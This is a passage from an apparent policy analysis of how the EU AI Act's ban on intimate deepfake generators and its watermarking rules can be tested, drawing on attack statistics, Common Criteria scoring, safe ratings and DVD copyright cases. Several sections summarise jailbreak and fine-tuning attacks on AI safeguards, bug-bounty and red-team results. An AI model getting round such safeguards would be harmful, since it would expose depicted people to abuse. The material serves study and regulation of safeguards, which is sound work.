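1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 3%, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 23 attempts and about 95% after 100. Whether these safeguards satisfy "reliably prevent" therefore depends on how many attempts are assumed, which the law does not state. To keep a user's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, or roughly one in 2,000.

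A provider can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after five, the same 3% rate gives that account a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Recital 12 includes usage restrictions and abuse detection among its examples of safeguards, along with data cleaning, refusal training, and filters on requests and outputs. A tester who switches off account suspensions to save time would miss part of the protection, but one who leaves them on would overrate it if they ignored the possibility of opening new accounts.

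Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose two systems' safeguards each fail on an average of 3% of attempts across a list of 100 test requests. In the first system, every request has a 3% chance of working on each attempt. In the second, three requests always work and the other 97 never do. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen request 100 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once with the first system and a 3% chance with the second. But once somebody publishes one of the three working requests, anyone who uses it succeeds with the second system on the first try.

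The word "reproducible" fits the second system well, because a regulator could repeat the working request in front of a judge. The first system is harder to classify, because no single request works reliably, yet a patient user can nearly always get it to produce the picture. If "reproducible" covered only requests that work again when repeated, a provider could escape the ban by making its safeguards fail at random. It seems more sensible to ask whether a stated procedure, such as 100 attempts by an ordinary user, would produce the output again.

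Clean test results are weaker evidence than they look. If *n* independent attempts all fail to get past the safeguards, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about

3/*n*.

This comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the highest success rate at which *n* failures in a row would still happen one time in 20. For 300 failed attempts, the limit is about 1%, as in the face-recognition example, and one success among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

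If 100 attempts to bypass a safeguard all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt is about 3%. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In general, a tester who makes only as many attempts as the expected attacker, and sees them all fail, cannot rule out a 95% chance that the attacker would succeed. To show with 95% confidence that a user with *k* attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester needs about 58 × *k* attempts without a success, or about 5,800 for a user who makes 100.

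Even 5,800 clean attempts would prove little if they were all blunt requests that any filter catches. The formula applies only to attempts like those in the test, and a user who has read a forum about bypassing filters will try different ones. A safeguard test therefore needs both a large sample and skilled people looking for attempts that the sample omits.

Testing also needs to count the lawful requests that the system refuses, because a generator that refuses every picture of a person would pass any test of prevention. The ban allows uses such as virtual clothes-fitting, medical simulations and artistic nudes that don't depict an identifiable person. A provider could argue that a safeguard blocking most of these is not "reasonable" for its system.

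### What counts as modifying the system

A person who uses an image generator through a website can change only the request and the settings. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy, remove the filters around it and train it further. Köver gives Stable Diffusion as an example. The test in Article 5(1a) is whether the prohibited output is available without "significant technical modification", so the outcome for these open-weight models may depend on what counts as "significant".

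If the significance of a modification depends on the effort it takes, a provider whose safeguards anyone can disable in a minute is responsible for the result. If it depends on the effect, disabling a safeguard is always significant, however easy it was, and the original provider is not responsible. A third approach, counting how many of the model's weights have changed, is probably the worst, since a small change to the weights can have a large effect on behaviour. The effort reading fits the purpose of the ban better because it gives developers a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove. However, it would also make a model's lawfulness depend on how easy other people's software has made it to modify.

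The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models, covers a broader range of attacks. For models that pose systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it calls for mitigations that are sufficiently robust "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. A *jailbreak* is a way of making requests that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model itself, a kind of modification that Article 5(1a) may exclude. Like recital 12, the code takes account of how the developer releases the model. However, "sufficiently", like "adequate", doesn't specify how robust the safeguards must be.

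In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two published methods for making a language model's safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning. They found that small changes in the test set-up, even a different random seed, could turn an apparent success into a failure. They concluded that such tests can easily make a safeguard seem more durable than it is. A developer who ran one version of the test could therefore honestly report that a safeguard was durable even though someone else could soon remove it.

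*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a more durable result. The team filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods. This finding is close in form to a security claim because it gives the attack budget in units that another laboratory can reproduce. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, and the figures don't carry over to image generators because the models tested were language models.

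### What published tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse in February 2025. They set out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which misuse and which attackers they address.
2. Describe the safeguards and how they are meant to meet those requirements.
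3. Collect and document evidence that they do.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

The first step supplies the threat model that Article 5(1a) lacks, and the fourth corresponds to the article's duty to correct reported misuse. Because the principles do not set a pass mark, two developers could follow all five steps and accept very different failure rates, though a reader could at least see the difference.

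The institute has also measured safeguards by how long experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to find a *universal jailbreak* for biological misuse in the first model and more than seven hours in the second. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for a wide range of prohibited requests. The institute had found such jailbreaks in every system it tested.

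These findings could support either side, depending on the legal phrase. Safeguards that take an expert 40 times as long to defeat are much stronger, and most people could not do seven hours of expert work. But if "reliably prevent" meant that no expert could ever succeed, every system in the study would fail. The seven hours are also the time needed to discover a jailbreak, and using one that somebody else has published may take only minutes.

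Developers also run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders to look for weaknesses. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype that screened requests and answers about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the company built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts, that version reduced the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

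By the rule above, no success among 183 participants shows only that fewer than about 1.6% of similar people would have succeeded. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the newer version to the public for a week. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts at conversation in total. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Four in 339 is about 1.2%, which is within the range the first result allowed. The comparison is rough, because the system, the questions and the participants all differed. It still illustrates why a claim that nobody broke a system should state how many people tried and how many hours they spent.

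All these figures concern text about weapons, while Article 5(1a) concerns pictures that thousands of ordinary people want to make. The evidence on image generators is less detailed. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, but users can get around the blocks. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated a spring test of six image generators in the autumn and found real safety improvements at only one company. Article 5 doesn't cover fake election pictures, but the repeat test is evidence that safeguards do not steadily improve by themselves, so a provider that passed in spring can't assume that its next model will pass.

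Testing whether a model will produce prohibited material raises a legal problem, because a successful test creates that material. Under Recital 13, the ban on child sexual abuse material does not prevent legitimate *red-teaming*, in which testers play the attacker, where national law provides a "without right" defence. Testers therefore depend on the law of each member state. The recital has no matching passage for intimate pictures of adults, but pictures that an adult volunteer has consented to are outside the ban, and testers can still use them to check whether a filter works.

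### From effort to risk

A count of hours or successful attempts does not by itself show whether safeguards are adequate. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues described how a hypothetical developer could connect such counts to a judgment of adequacy. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for hazardous installations.

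The developer in the example first has a red team attack the safeguards and estimates the effort it takes to evade them. It then puts this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort would discourage people from misusing the system and how much harm would remain. Finally, the developer compares the remaining risk with a limit it set beforehand.

As a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a system, and that 98% of them would give up before spending the seven hours it takes to evade the safeguards. About 20 would succeed. If someone then published a jailbreak that worked in five minutes, nearly all 1,000 might succeed. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer update the risk estimate throughout deployment, so that it rises when a new jailbreak appears and the developer can respond before the risk passes the limit.

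The method gives "sufficiently reduce" a meaning by estimating how much misuse there would be with and without the safeguards. Its weakness is that the developer has to rely on expert judgment for some inputs. A red team can measure how many hours it takes to get past the safeguards, but nobody can directly observe how many people would try or when they would give up. If the share of people who persist were 10% instead of 2%, five times as many would get through. But a regulator reading the safety case could see this assumption and dispute it, which is an advantage over a bare assurance that the safeguards are strong.

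Some of the inputs may be easier to estimate for intimate imagery than for weapons. Misuse is frequent, so a provider that runs its own service could count blocked requests, suspended accounts and complaints. Recital 12 suggests that providers who keep control of a system could track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. A developer of open-weight models sees none of this data once people run the model on their own computers.

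### Who answers for a jailbreak

Writing in April about the draft texts, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported the ban but opposed holding providers liable for every successful jailbreak. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, they argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, and that users trade new methods in online forums. Making providers liable for any bypass would therefore make every capable image generator illegal. They proposed banning only systems without adequate safeguards, and not those whose safeguards people can bypass "only with considerable effort". They also proposed that anyone who strips the safeguards from a model and builds a new system on it should be liable instead of the original developer.

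They were especially concerned about open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify. According to Köver, AlgorithmWatch warns that making these developers responsible for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

The argument for holding providers to account starts with the harm to victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were online at the time. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside the person's portrait or biography. Shultz and colleagues object that existing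 EU rules apply only after the harm is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They want the new ban fully enforced, including against the misuse of open-weight models.

The AI Act is also hard to apply to private users, because its rules on use apply to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Criminal law may apply to them, but they are numerous and often anonymous. A provider that improves one filter protects everyone whose photograph a user might upload. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing pictures afterwards is not nearly enough and that the Commission would hold providers to account if they did too little.

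Shultz and colleagues would extend responsibility further, to app stores, payment companies and website hosts, through "failure to prevent" liability modelled on British law. British offences of this kind generally excuse a company that had adequate or reasonable procedures. Extending liability would give more companies a duty to prevent abuse, but each would still have to determine what counts as adequate.

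The final text adopts parts of both positions. A single jailbreak does not make a system illegal, and a provider can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable and adequate. But those safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention, and the provider must respond to circumvention that it observes or hears about. The text did not adopt AlgorithmWatch's "considerable effort" as the test, and that standard may have been no better, since it also has no unit of measurement.

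The text is less clear about open models than some accounts of it. Köver writes that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result as a separate new system. AlgorithmWatch had asked for that rule, but it does not appear in those terms in Article 5(1a) or recital 12. Recital 12 bans a deployer from circumventing safeguards to make the prohibited material, and it lets the duty to correct misuse vary with how the provider released the system. The original developer's position still depends on whether the modification was "significant" and whether the safeguards were adequate.

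AlgorithmWatch's argument is strongest for a previously unknown jailbreak. If an expert needed seven hours to find it and the provider blocked it the next day, a fine would punish the provider for a weakness that every tested system has had in some form. The argument is much weaker if the method has been public for months and still works, because further misuse is foreseeable and reported. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann accept this, since they would protect only providers that also take corrective action.

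Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so the European Parliament and Council expect less correction from them after release. For the same reason, a regulator could expect more testing before release, including tests of whether the safeguards survive further training.

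## How other fields decide that a protection is strong enough

AlgorithmWatch's "considerable effort" and California's "extraordinarily difficult" have no unit of measurement. Laboratories that certify computer products and safes measure a protection's strength in points or minutes. The EU's new cybersecurity law largely avoids the need for a unit by banning known weaknesses. In copyright law, judges had to decide whether a protection could still be "effective" after a teenager had helped to break it.

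### Points for attacker effort

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying that computer products meet security requirements set in advance. By March 2021, 31 governmental organisations had joined the arrangement for recognising its certificates, according to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022). The developer states how capable an attacker the product should withstand. Evaluators then look for attacks and give each one a score, called its *attack potential*, for the effort needed to find it and carry it out.

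The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), awards points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to a fortnight and 4 for up to a month; then 3 more for each extra month until the total is 13 (at four months), and 2 more for each month after that, to a maximum of 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
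| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none (the attack cannot work) |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient attacker is familiar with how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and how to devise new attacks. Knowledge is "critical" if only a few people at the developer have it. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack uses up. Specialised equipment is anything an attacker can acquire without undue effort, such as a few hundred linked computers.

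Evaluators add up the points for each successful attack and compare the total with these bands.

| Total | Attack potential required | Highest level of certification still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

The easiest successful attack determines the result. If a developer claims level 5 and an evaluator breaks the product with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails, because level 5 requires it to withstand every attacker up to and including those rated High.

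The manual's example is a terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7654 are not allowed. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after subtracting the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong entries, but it resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can try five numbers every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without triggering the lock. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours.

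That is more than a day and less than a week, so elapsed time adds one point. A layman could do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, which adds no points. The manual therefore gives a total of 1, which it classes as below Basic. The "easy" access it assumes should add a second point under its own tables, and any total from 0 to 9 counts as Basic. These mistakes don't affect the outcome, since the terminal fails at every level.

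The example also shows that the method's points don't include a success rate. The attacker has about an even chance of succeeding after 42 hours, but already has a 1.2% chance after the first hour. The manual leaves "unlikely chance occurrences" out of the basic model, though evaluators may cite them to justify a different rating. A law that has to limit how often a protection fails would need to state that limit separately.

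A phrase like "extraordinarily difficult" covers kinds of effort that have no common unit, so Common Criteria assigns them points by convention. An attack scores 6 points if it requires an expert's skill and 13 if it requires four months of work. The manual says these values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes one such adjustment in *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). Such a convention may be good enough for law, because two laboratories that apply the same table can at least identify specifically where they disagree.

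A table for AI watermarks would need more than small adjustments. Someone who has saved a marked picture can work on it at home for as long as they like, so the window of opportunity usually adds no points. A strict limit on queries to the detector could add some if the attack needs the detector. If the design is public and the attack runs on an ordinary computer, knowledge and equipment add no points either. That leaves only time and expertise, and an expert's attack would have to take more than six months to reach 25 points. The scale is also too coarse at the low end for AI safeguards. A ten-minute attack would get zero points for time, and so would one that took about seven hours, as long as the UK institute's experts needed to find a jailbreak.

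### Minutes with a drill

Safe testers measure effort more directly, by attacking the safe. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition of the European standard, EN 1143-1. A test team studies the manufacturer's drawings, chooses the tools and method it expects to give the safe its lowest score, and starts cutting. The result, in *resistance units*, is

(minutes of tool use × highest tool coefficient) + basic values of all the tools.

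The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might give a burglar away. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, transport and use. Suppose the highest coefficient is 5, the basic values add up to 20, and the team gets in after 20 minutes. Multiplying the minutes by the coefficient and adding the basic values gives 20 × 5 + 20 = 120 units, the minimum for complete access to a grade III safe. If a quieter method with a coefficient of 2 and the same basic values took 40 minutes, the score would be only 100 and the safe would not qualify for grade III. The slower attack counts as the easier one because a burglar is less likely to be caught while using it.

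The standard defines success exactly. The team has gained partial access when it can push a test block, such as a cylinder 125 mm across, through the hole, and complete access when a cylinder 350 mm across fits or the door opens. This avoids the kind of argument that watermark researchers have over image quality. The highest grade for a safe, X, requires 900 units for partial access and 1,350 for complete access.

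American safe ratings include the test time in their names. In the classes listed by UL (2009), TL-30 covers tool attacks on the door and front face, while TXTL-60X6 adds torches and explosives and covers the whole body. The 30 and 60 are minutes of net working time. According to the dealer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool touches the safe, so a burglary of a safe rated for 30 minutes would take much longer than that. According to the European standard, too, real attacks are likely to take considerably longer than its tests, and the results depend on the testers' skill.

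Much of this could apply to watermarks and safeguards. A regulator could name the tools, give the testers the design documents, define success in advance and report the time. But a safe only has to hold out until an alarm brings someone or the burglar gives up, so 30 minutes can be enough. Nobody interrupts someone removing a watermark on their own computer, so a 30-minute delay protects very little. The comparison works better for a chatbot run by its provider, who can watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account. The useful measure is then whether the safeguards hold for longer than the provider takes to notice the attempts.

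### No known exploitable vulnerabilities

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include software and connected devices. The European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* require, among other things, that products be made available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), most duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours.

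The rule does not demand a product without any vulnerabilities, as Sorena's compliance guide *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch* points out. It applies based on the manufacturer's risk assessment, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance in July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects those authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess products under EU law) to refer to it.

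Under the guidance, a manufacturer that knows of an exploitable vulnerability must weigh its severity, how easily it can be exploited and the possible harm against any genuine reason for a short delay. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of a slightly later release that would also fix other vulnerabilities. Cost, commercial strategy and the manufacturer's appetite for risk are not sufficient reasons on their own. This is stricter than Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which expressly takes the cost of marking into account.

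An authority applying this rule has to establish which flaws were known on the release date, whether an attacker could use them, and why the manufacturer did not fix them before release. It can do much of this from documents, and it doesn't have to estimate how many months the product would withstand an expert. But whether a flaw is "exploitable" still depends partly on the effort an attack requires. Common Criteria evaluators call a weakness "residual" if attackers of the assumed strength can't use it, so the same flaw may be exploitable by a specialist but not by an amateur.

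For AI, the rule would work well against failures that a provider could easily have avoided, such as a watermark that cropping removes or a jailbreak that has been public for months. It would work badly as a general standard. Abud and colleagues found no image watermark that withstood every attack, and the UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. A manufacturer can usually fix a faulty password check, but nobody can block every known method of removing a watermark. Applied literally, the rule could keep every marked generator off the market. An enforcer would have to limit it to weaknesses that a better available mark does not share, and would then be comparing products again, as under the feasibility clause.

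The word "known" also gives companies an incentive to test less, because they would then know of fewer risks. The duty to assess risks counteracts this only if someone checks how thorough the assessment was.

### When a broken lock is still "effective"

US copyright law prohibits supplying tools that get around a technical measure which "effectively controls access" to a work. Film studios encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS), using keys that only licensed players and drives were supposed to contain. In 1999 a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two others worked out the algorithm and keys by studying a licensed player, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*. DeCSS, a program anyone could use to decrypt a DVD, soon spread online.

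The studios sued people who had posted DeCSS. The defendants argued that CSS, with its short 40-bit key, was too weak to control access "effectively". In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), a federal court in New York rejected this as a matter of law. Under the statute, a measure controls access effectively if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", a person needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to gain access. In ordinary use, without DeCSS, playing a DVD requires the keys, so CSS qualified regardless of its strength. The court added that under the defendants' reading, the law would protect only measures that nobody could get around, which don't need protection. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2001.

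Finnish judges disagreed about whether CSS was effective. Under the EU Copyright Directive, a measure is effective if it "achieves its protection objective", which sounds more like a test of results. Two people had published instructions for getting around CSS on an internet forum, partly to provoke a ruling. In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court ruled in their favour, holding that CSS could "no longer be held 'effective' as defined in law" because people could easily download dozens of free programs that defeated it. Välimäki, who was the defence lawyer and so not a neutral observer, describes the case in detail in *Legal limits of technological protection measures in Europe* (2009). The body that licenses CSS replied that American courts had found it effective (IP-Watch, *Case Could Signal Weakening of Digital Rights Management in Europe*, 2007).

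The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 22 May 2008. It reasoned that the studios intended CSS, in normal use, to restrict copying, and that a normal user would not bypass it by accident. If courts judged a measure only by what end users could do, almost any measure would stop being effective once someone illegally broke it. The court convicted both defendants but imposed no fine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. When Välimäki wrote, a later case against a third person was still on appeal.

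Välimäki objects that a right holder always intends a protection to work, so on this reading the word "effective" excludes nothing. The defence also disputed the facts. Its account, Turre's *Court of Appeal overturned the CSS decision*, reports that the appeal judges assumed Linux users needed special software to watch a DVD, although a police expert had testified that a fresh installation of one Linux system played the disc straight away. The appeal court had not held an oral hearing.

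Välimäki lists several tests that a court could use instead, each based on a different attacker. If the test is whether an average security expert can get around the measure, CSS plainly fails. If the test is whether the average user can, the court needs evidence about what average users do. The prosecution submitted an opinion that most DVD buyers were not making unauthorised copies, but Välimäki notes that it cited no study. The Finnish Copyright Council, which advises the government, took a third approach, asking how many private individuals could actually use the two pages of code that the defendants had published.

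These rulings show that a court may interpret a word like "effective" according to a protection's purpose and ignore how well it works. They should not carry over directly to watermarks, because the duty falls on a different party. Calling a weak lock effective in the DVD cases made the people who broke it liable, whereas calling a weak watermark effective would excuse the company that chose it. The argument that weak locks need the law's help also makes no sense under a statute that requires strong protection.

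The wording of the newer laws supports the same conclusion. California's phrase concerns how difficult a mark is to remove, and a mark that works only until someone tries to remove it can hardly qualify. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 define "effective" more like the DVD cases do, but they cover attacks separately under "robust". The DVD reasoning would fit better in a law against removing marks, like the seven bills that Fábrega and colleagues found. A defendant who had removed a weak mark might argue that it deserved no protection, but *Reimerdes* suggests that the argument would fail.

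### Why an effort rating would expire sooner for AI

An effort rating describes how much effort an attack takes at the time of the evaluation. Suppose an attack on a software product takes an expert five months (15 points for time and 6 for expertise) and requires restricted information (3) and specialised equipment (4). The total of 28 is rated Beyond High. If the expert then publishes a program that anyone can download and run in an afternoon, the next attack on the same product scores 0. Common Criteria's manual notes that people sometimes create attack tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely.

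The smartcard method deals with this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. In slides comparing the two methods, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, shows that the time an attacker needs can add up to 6 points for finding an attack and up to 10 for repeating it. A physical attack on a card can score highly on both, because a thief with a second card may have to go back to the laboratory. A software attack, such as the winning one on StegaStamp in the NeurIPS contest, may score highly for finding and almost nothing for repeating, and the score for repeating is usually the one that matters for a watermark. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and considers remote attacks on connected devices much more important than physical ones.

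Developers also change AI models often, so a rating may describe a version that nobody uses any more. One response is to make evaluations shorter. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, under which evaluators plan a set amount of work in advance, including attack-potential calculations. A provider could repeat such an evaluation for each major release, though evaluators with less time will probably find fewer attacks.

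Frequent changes can help defenders too. GlobalPlatform notes that connected devices often receive regular patches, while smartcards are hard to update. A provider that runs its own chatbot can block a new jailbreak the same day. Watermarks are more like smartcards, because a better mark in future pictures does not protect the ones people have already downloaded.

AI tools that help attackers are another reason for ratings to expire. If an AI agent lets a layman do an expert's work, the attack's score falls by 6 points. If the agent also cuts the time needed from more than six months to one month, the score falls by another 15. An attack that scored 25 from time and expertise alone would then score 4, and the product would drop from the highest level to failing every level without anyone publishing a tool. A Common Criteria rule for products built from previously evaluated components could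 help. Evaluators don't normally re-examine weaknesses in these products that were already public, but they must do so if new technology has made an attack significantly easier. For AI protections, that exception might have to become the normal procedure.

### Proposals to rate attacks on AI

Researchers have proposed parts of an effort rating for AI, but the proposals discussed here do not amount to a table like the one in Common Criteria. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), a study of attacks on neural networks and similar systems, comes closest. It recommends classifying attacks by the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the resources the attack requires. It also recommends assuming, as cryptographers do, that as little as possible about the system is secret. Under that assumption, a provider could not earn points for keeping its watermark's design confidential.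 The paper also warns that defences which don't adapt can create a false sense of security, because an attacker who learns how they work can modify the attack.

Another survey titled *SoK*, from 2024, covered AI systems built from several components. It reported that the field lacked a way to classify attacks across all the layers of such a system, and it called for severity scores based on the target's sensitivity and the capabilities an attacker needs. It also noted that an attack anyone can launch remotely threatens more systems than one that needs physical access. Such severity scores would rank weaknesses for repair, which is easier than deciding whether a product is strong enough to sell.

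A third proposal, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a catalogue for assessing AI applications. Its risk area "control of dynamics" covers new threats and established safeguards that become less effective over time. An assessor using the catalogue would therefore have to consider whether a safeguard still works as well as it once did, which a single score from a past evaluation does not show.

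The 2020 study also points out that a reasonable attacker will probably not attack the AI system if there is an easier way to reach the same goal. This limits what any watermark rating can show. Someone who wants an unmarked picture of a flooded street can try to strip the mark from one generator's output, or can use another that adds no mark. A high score for resisting removal would be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of how hard it is to obtain a convincing fake. California's phrase covers only removal, so a provider could satisfy it completely while a fraudster switched to a generator without watermarks.

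## What a certificate for an AI safeguard would have to state

A score for attacker effort would be one entry in a *certificate*, a dated document that states what someone tested, in which version, against which attackers and with what results. Neither California's Act nor Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to publish one. The closest equivalent in use is a European code of practice that lists the tests providers must run on their marks.

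### The EU's code on AI-generated content

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June. According to the Commission, about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Signatories must carry out every measure worded with "will", but measures worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

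Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need at least digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-made and an imperceptible watermark. A provider may use a different technique if it can prove that the technique works at least as well as these two layers. Providers may also keep a log or fingerprint of every output, but that is not enough on its own.

There are two exceptions. Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. A physical product that generates content in a closed environment and prevents anyone from exporting it also needs only one layer. If that layer is metadata, the provider doesn't have to show that the metadata is robust.

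For plain text, the code requires a watermark only above 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), because many shorter texts can't carry one with even basic reliability. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that watermarks in plain text may be less reliable than other marks, and they let providers restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission also does not expect marks in computer code, image captions or messages that only machines read.

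For other content that may reach the public, the provider must offer everyone a free detector. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Anyone who checks a file can download a signed result containing at least a timestamp, an identifier for the detector and a *hash*, a short code computed from the file. If the file later turns up in a dispute, the hash shows whether it is the one the detector examined. The result doesn't have to include the detector's error rate, so a judge would have to look for that elsewhere.

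### What signatories must test

A provider has to test its marks before releasing a system and regularly afterwards. It first measures how often the detector errs on unaltered content, using both its own marked output and other material. The samples must vary in length, size and subject and, as far as possible, be ones the provider did not use to develop the system.

It then repeats the measurements after ordinary processing. The code lists changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, noise and screenshots, and changes that move things, such as cropping, rotation and, for text, paraphrase and translation. A third group takes the content out of digital form and back, for example by printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen. The code gives no settings for any of these, so one provider could test light compression and another heavy.

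Finally, the provider assesses deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto other content, removing it, and regenerating the content with another model, and chooses which attacks are plausible for its type of content. Under the code, providers are to measure resistance to attack by whether their system can verify that nobody has tampered with a mark. This works for forgery but not for removal, since a picture with no mark has nothing to verify. The code also calls for the same error rates as in the first test, but its glossary defines an error rate as the probability of misclassifying content *as* AI-generated. Read literally, this definition counts false positives and leaves out missed marks, though the drafters can hardly have intended that.

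The code sets no pass mark. It calls for "a high level of reliability", "low error rates" and "intended performance levels", and it states that there is no quantitative measure for effectiveness, one of the four legal requirements. Until the Commission's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, providers test against their own. They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under an earlier draft, a provider that departed from the standard approach would have needed independently verified benchmarks to show that its own approach was as good. Under the final text, documented internal testing is enough for now, subject to review by the authorities.

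The results also do not have to be made public. A signatory must document how it complies and give the documentation to a market surveillance authority that makes a reasoned request, and the AI Act protects any trade secrets the documentation contains. The code gives rivals, newspapers and buyers no right to see it.

### What signing proves

On 8 July the Commission found the code adequate for demonstrating compliance, and on 9 July the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion. A signatory can therefore rely on the code with any national authority in the EU. But under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* notes that authorities can still investigate signatories but may treat adherence as a reason to reduce a fine.

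A provider that doesn't sign the code must show in another way that its measures are adequate. It may have to compare them with the code point by point and can expect more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. Signing mainly affects how much a provider has to explain. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how the authorities assess compliance.

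The guidelines have even less force. In July the European Commission approved only their content, and they were to apply once it had formally adopted them in all languages (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By early November the Commission had posted translations on its website and described the guidelines there as adopted.

### A proposed certificate for text watermarks

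Delbianco and colleagues have proposed a certificate that would supply much of what the code leaves out. They designed it for watermarks in text and stress that it would not be an official EU certificate of conformity. The table summarises its nine fields.

| Field | What the provider would state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, watermark and detector, and the period for which each secret key is in use |
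| Population | Languages, subjects, lengths, how predictable the text is, and what the certificate excludes |
| Labels | How the testers knew which texts carried the mark |
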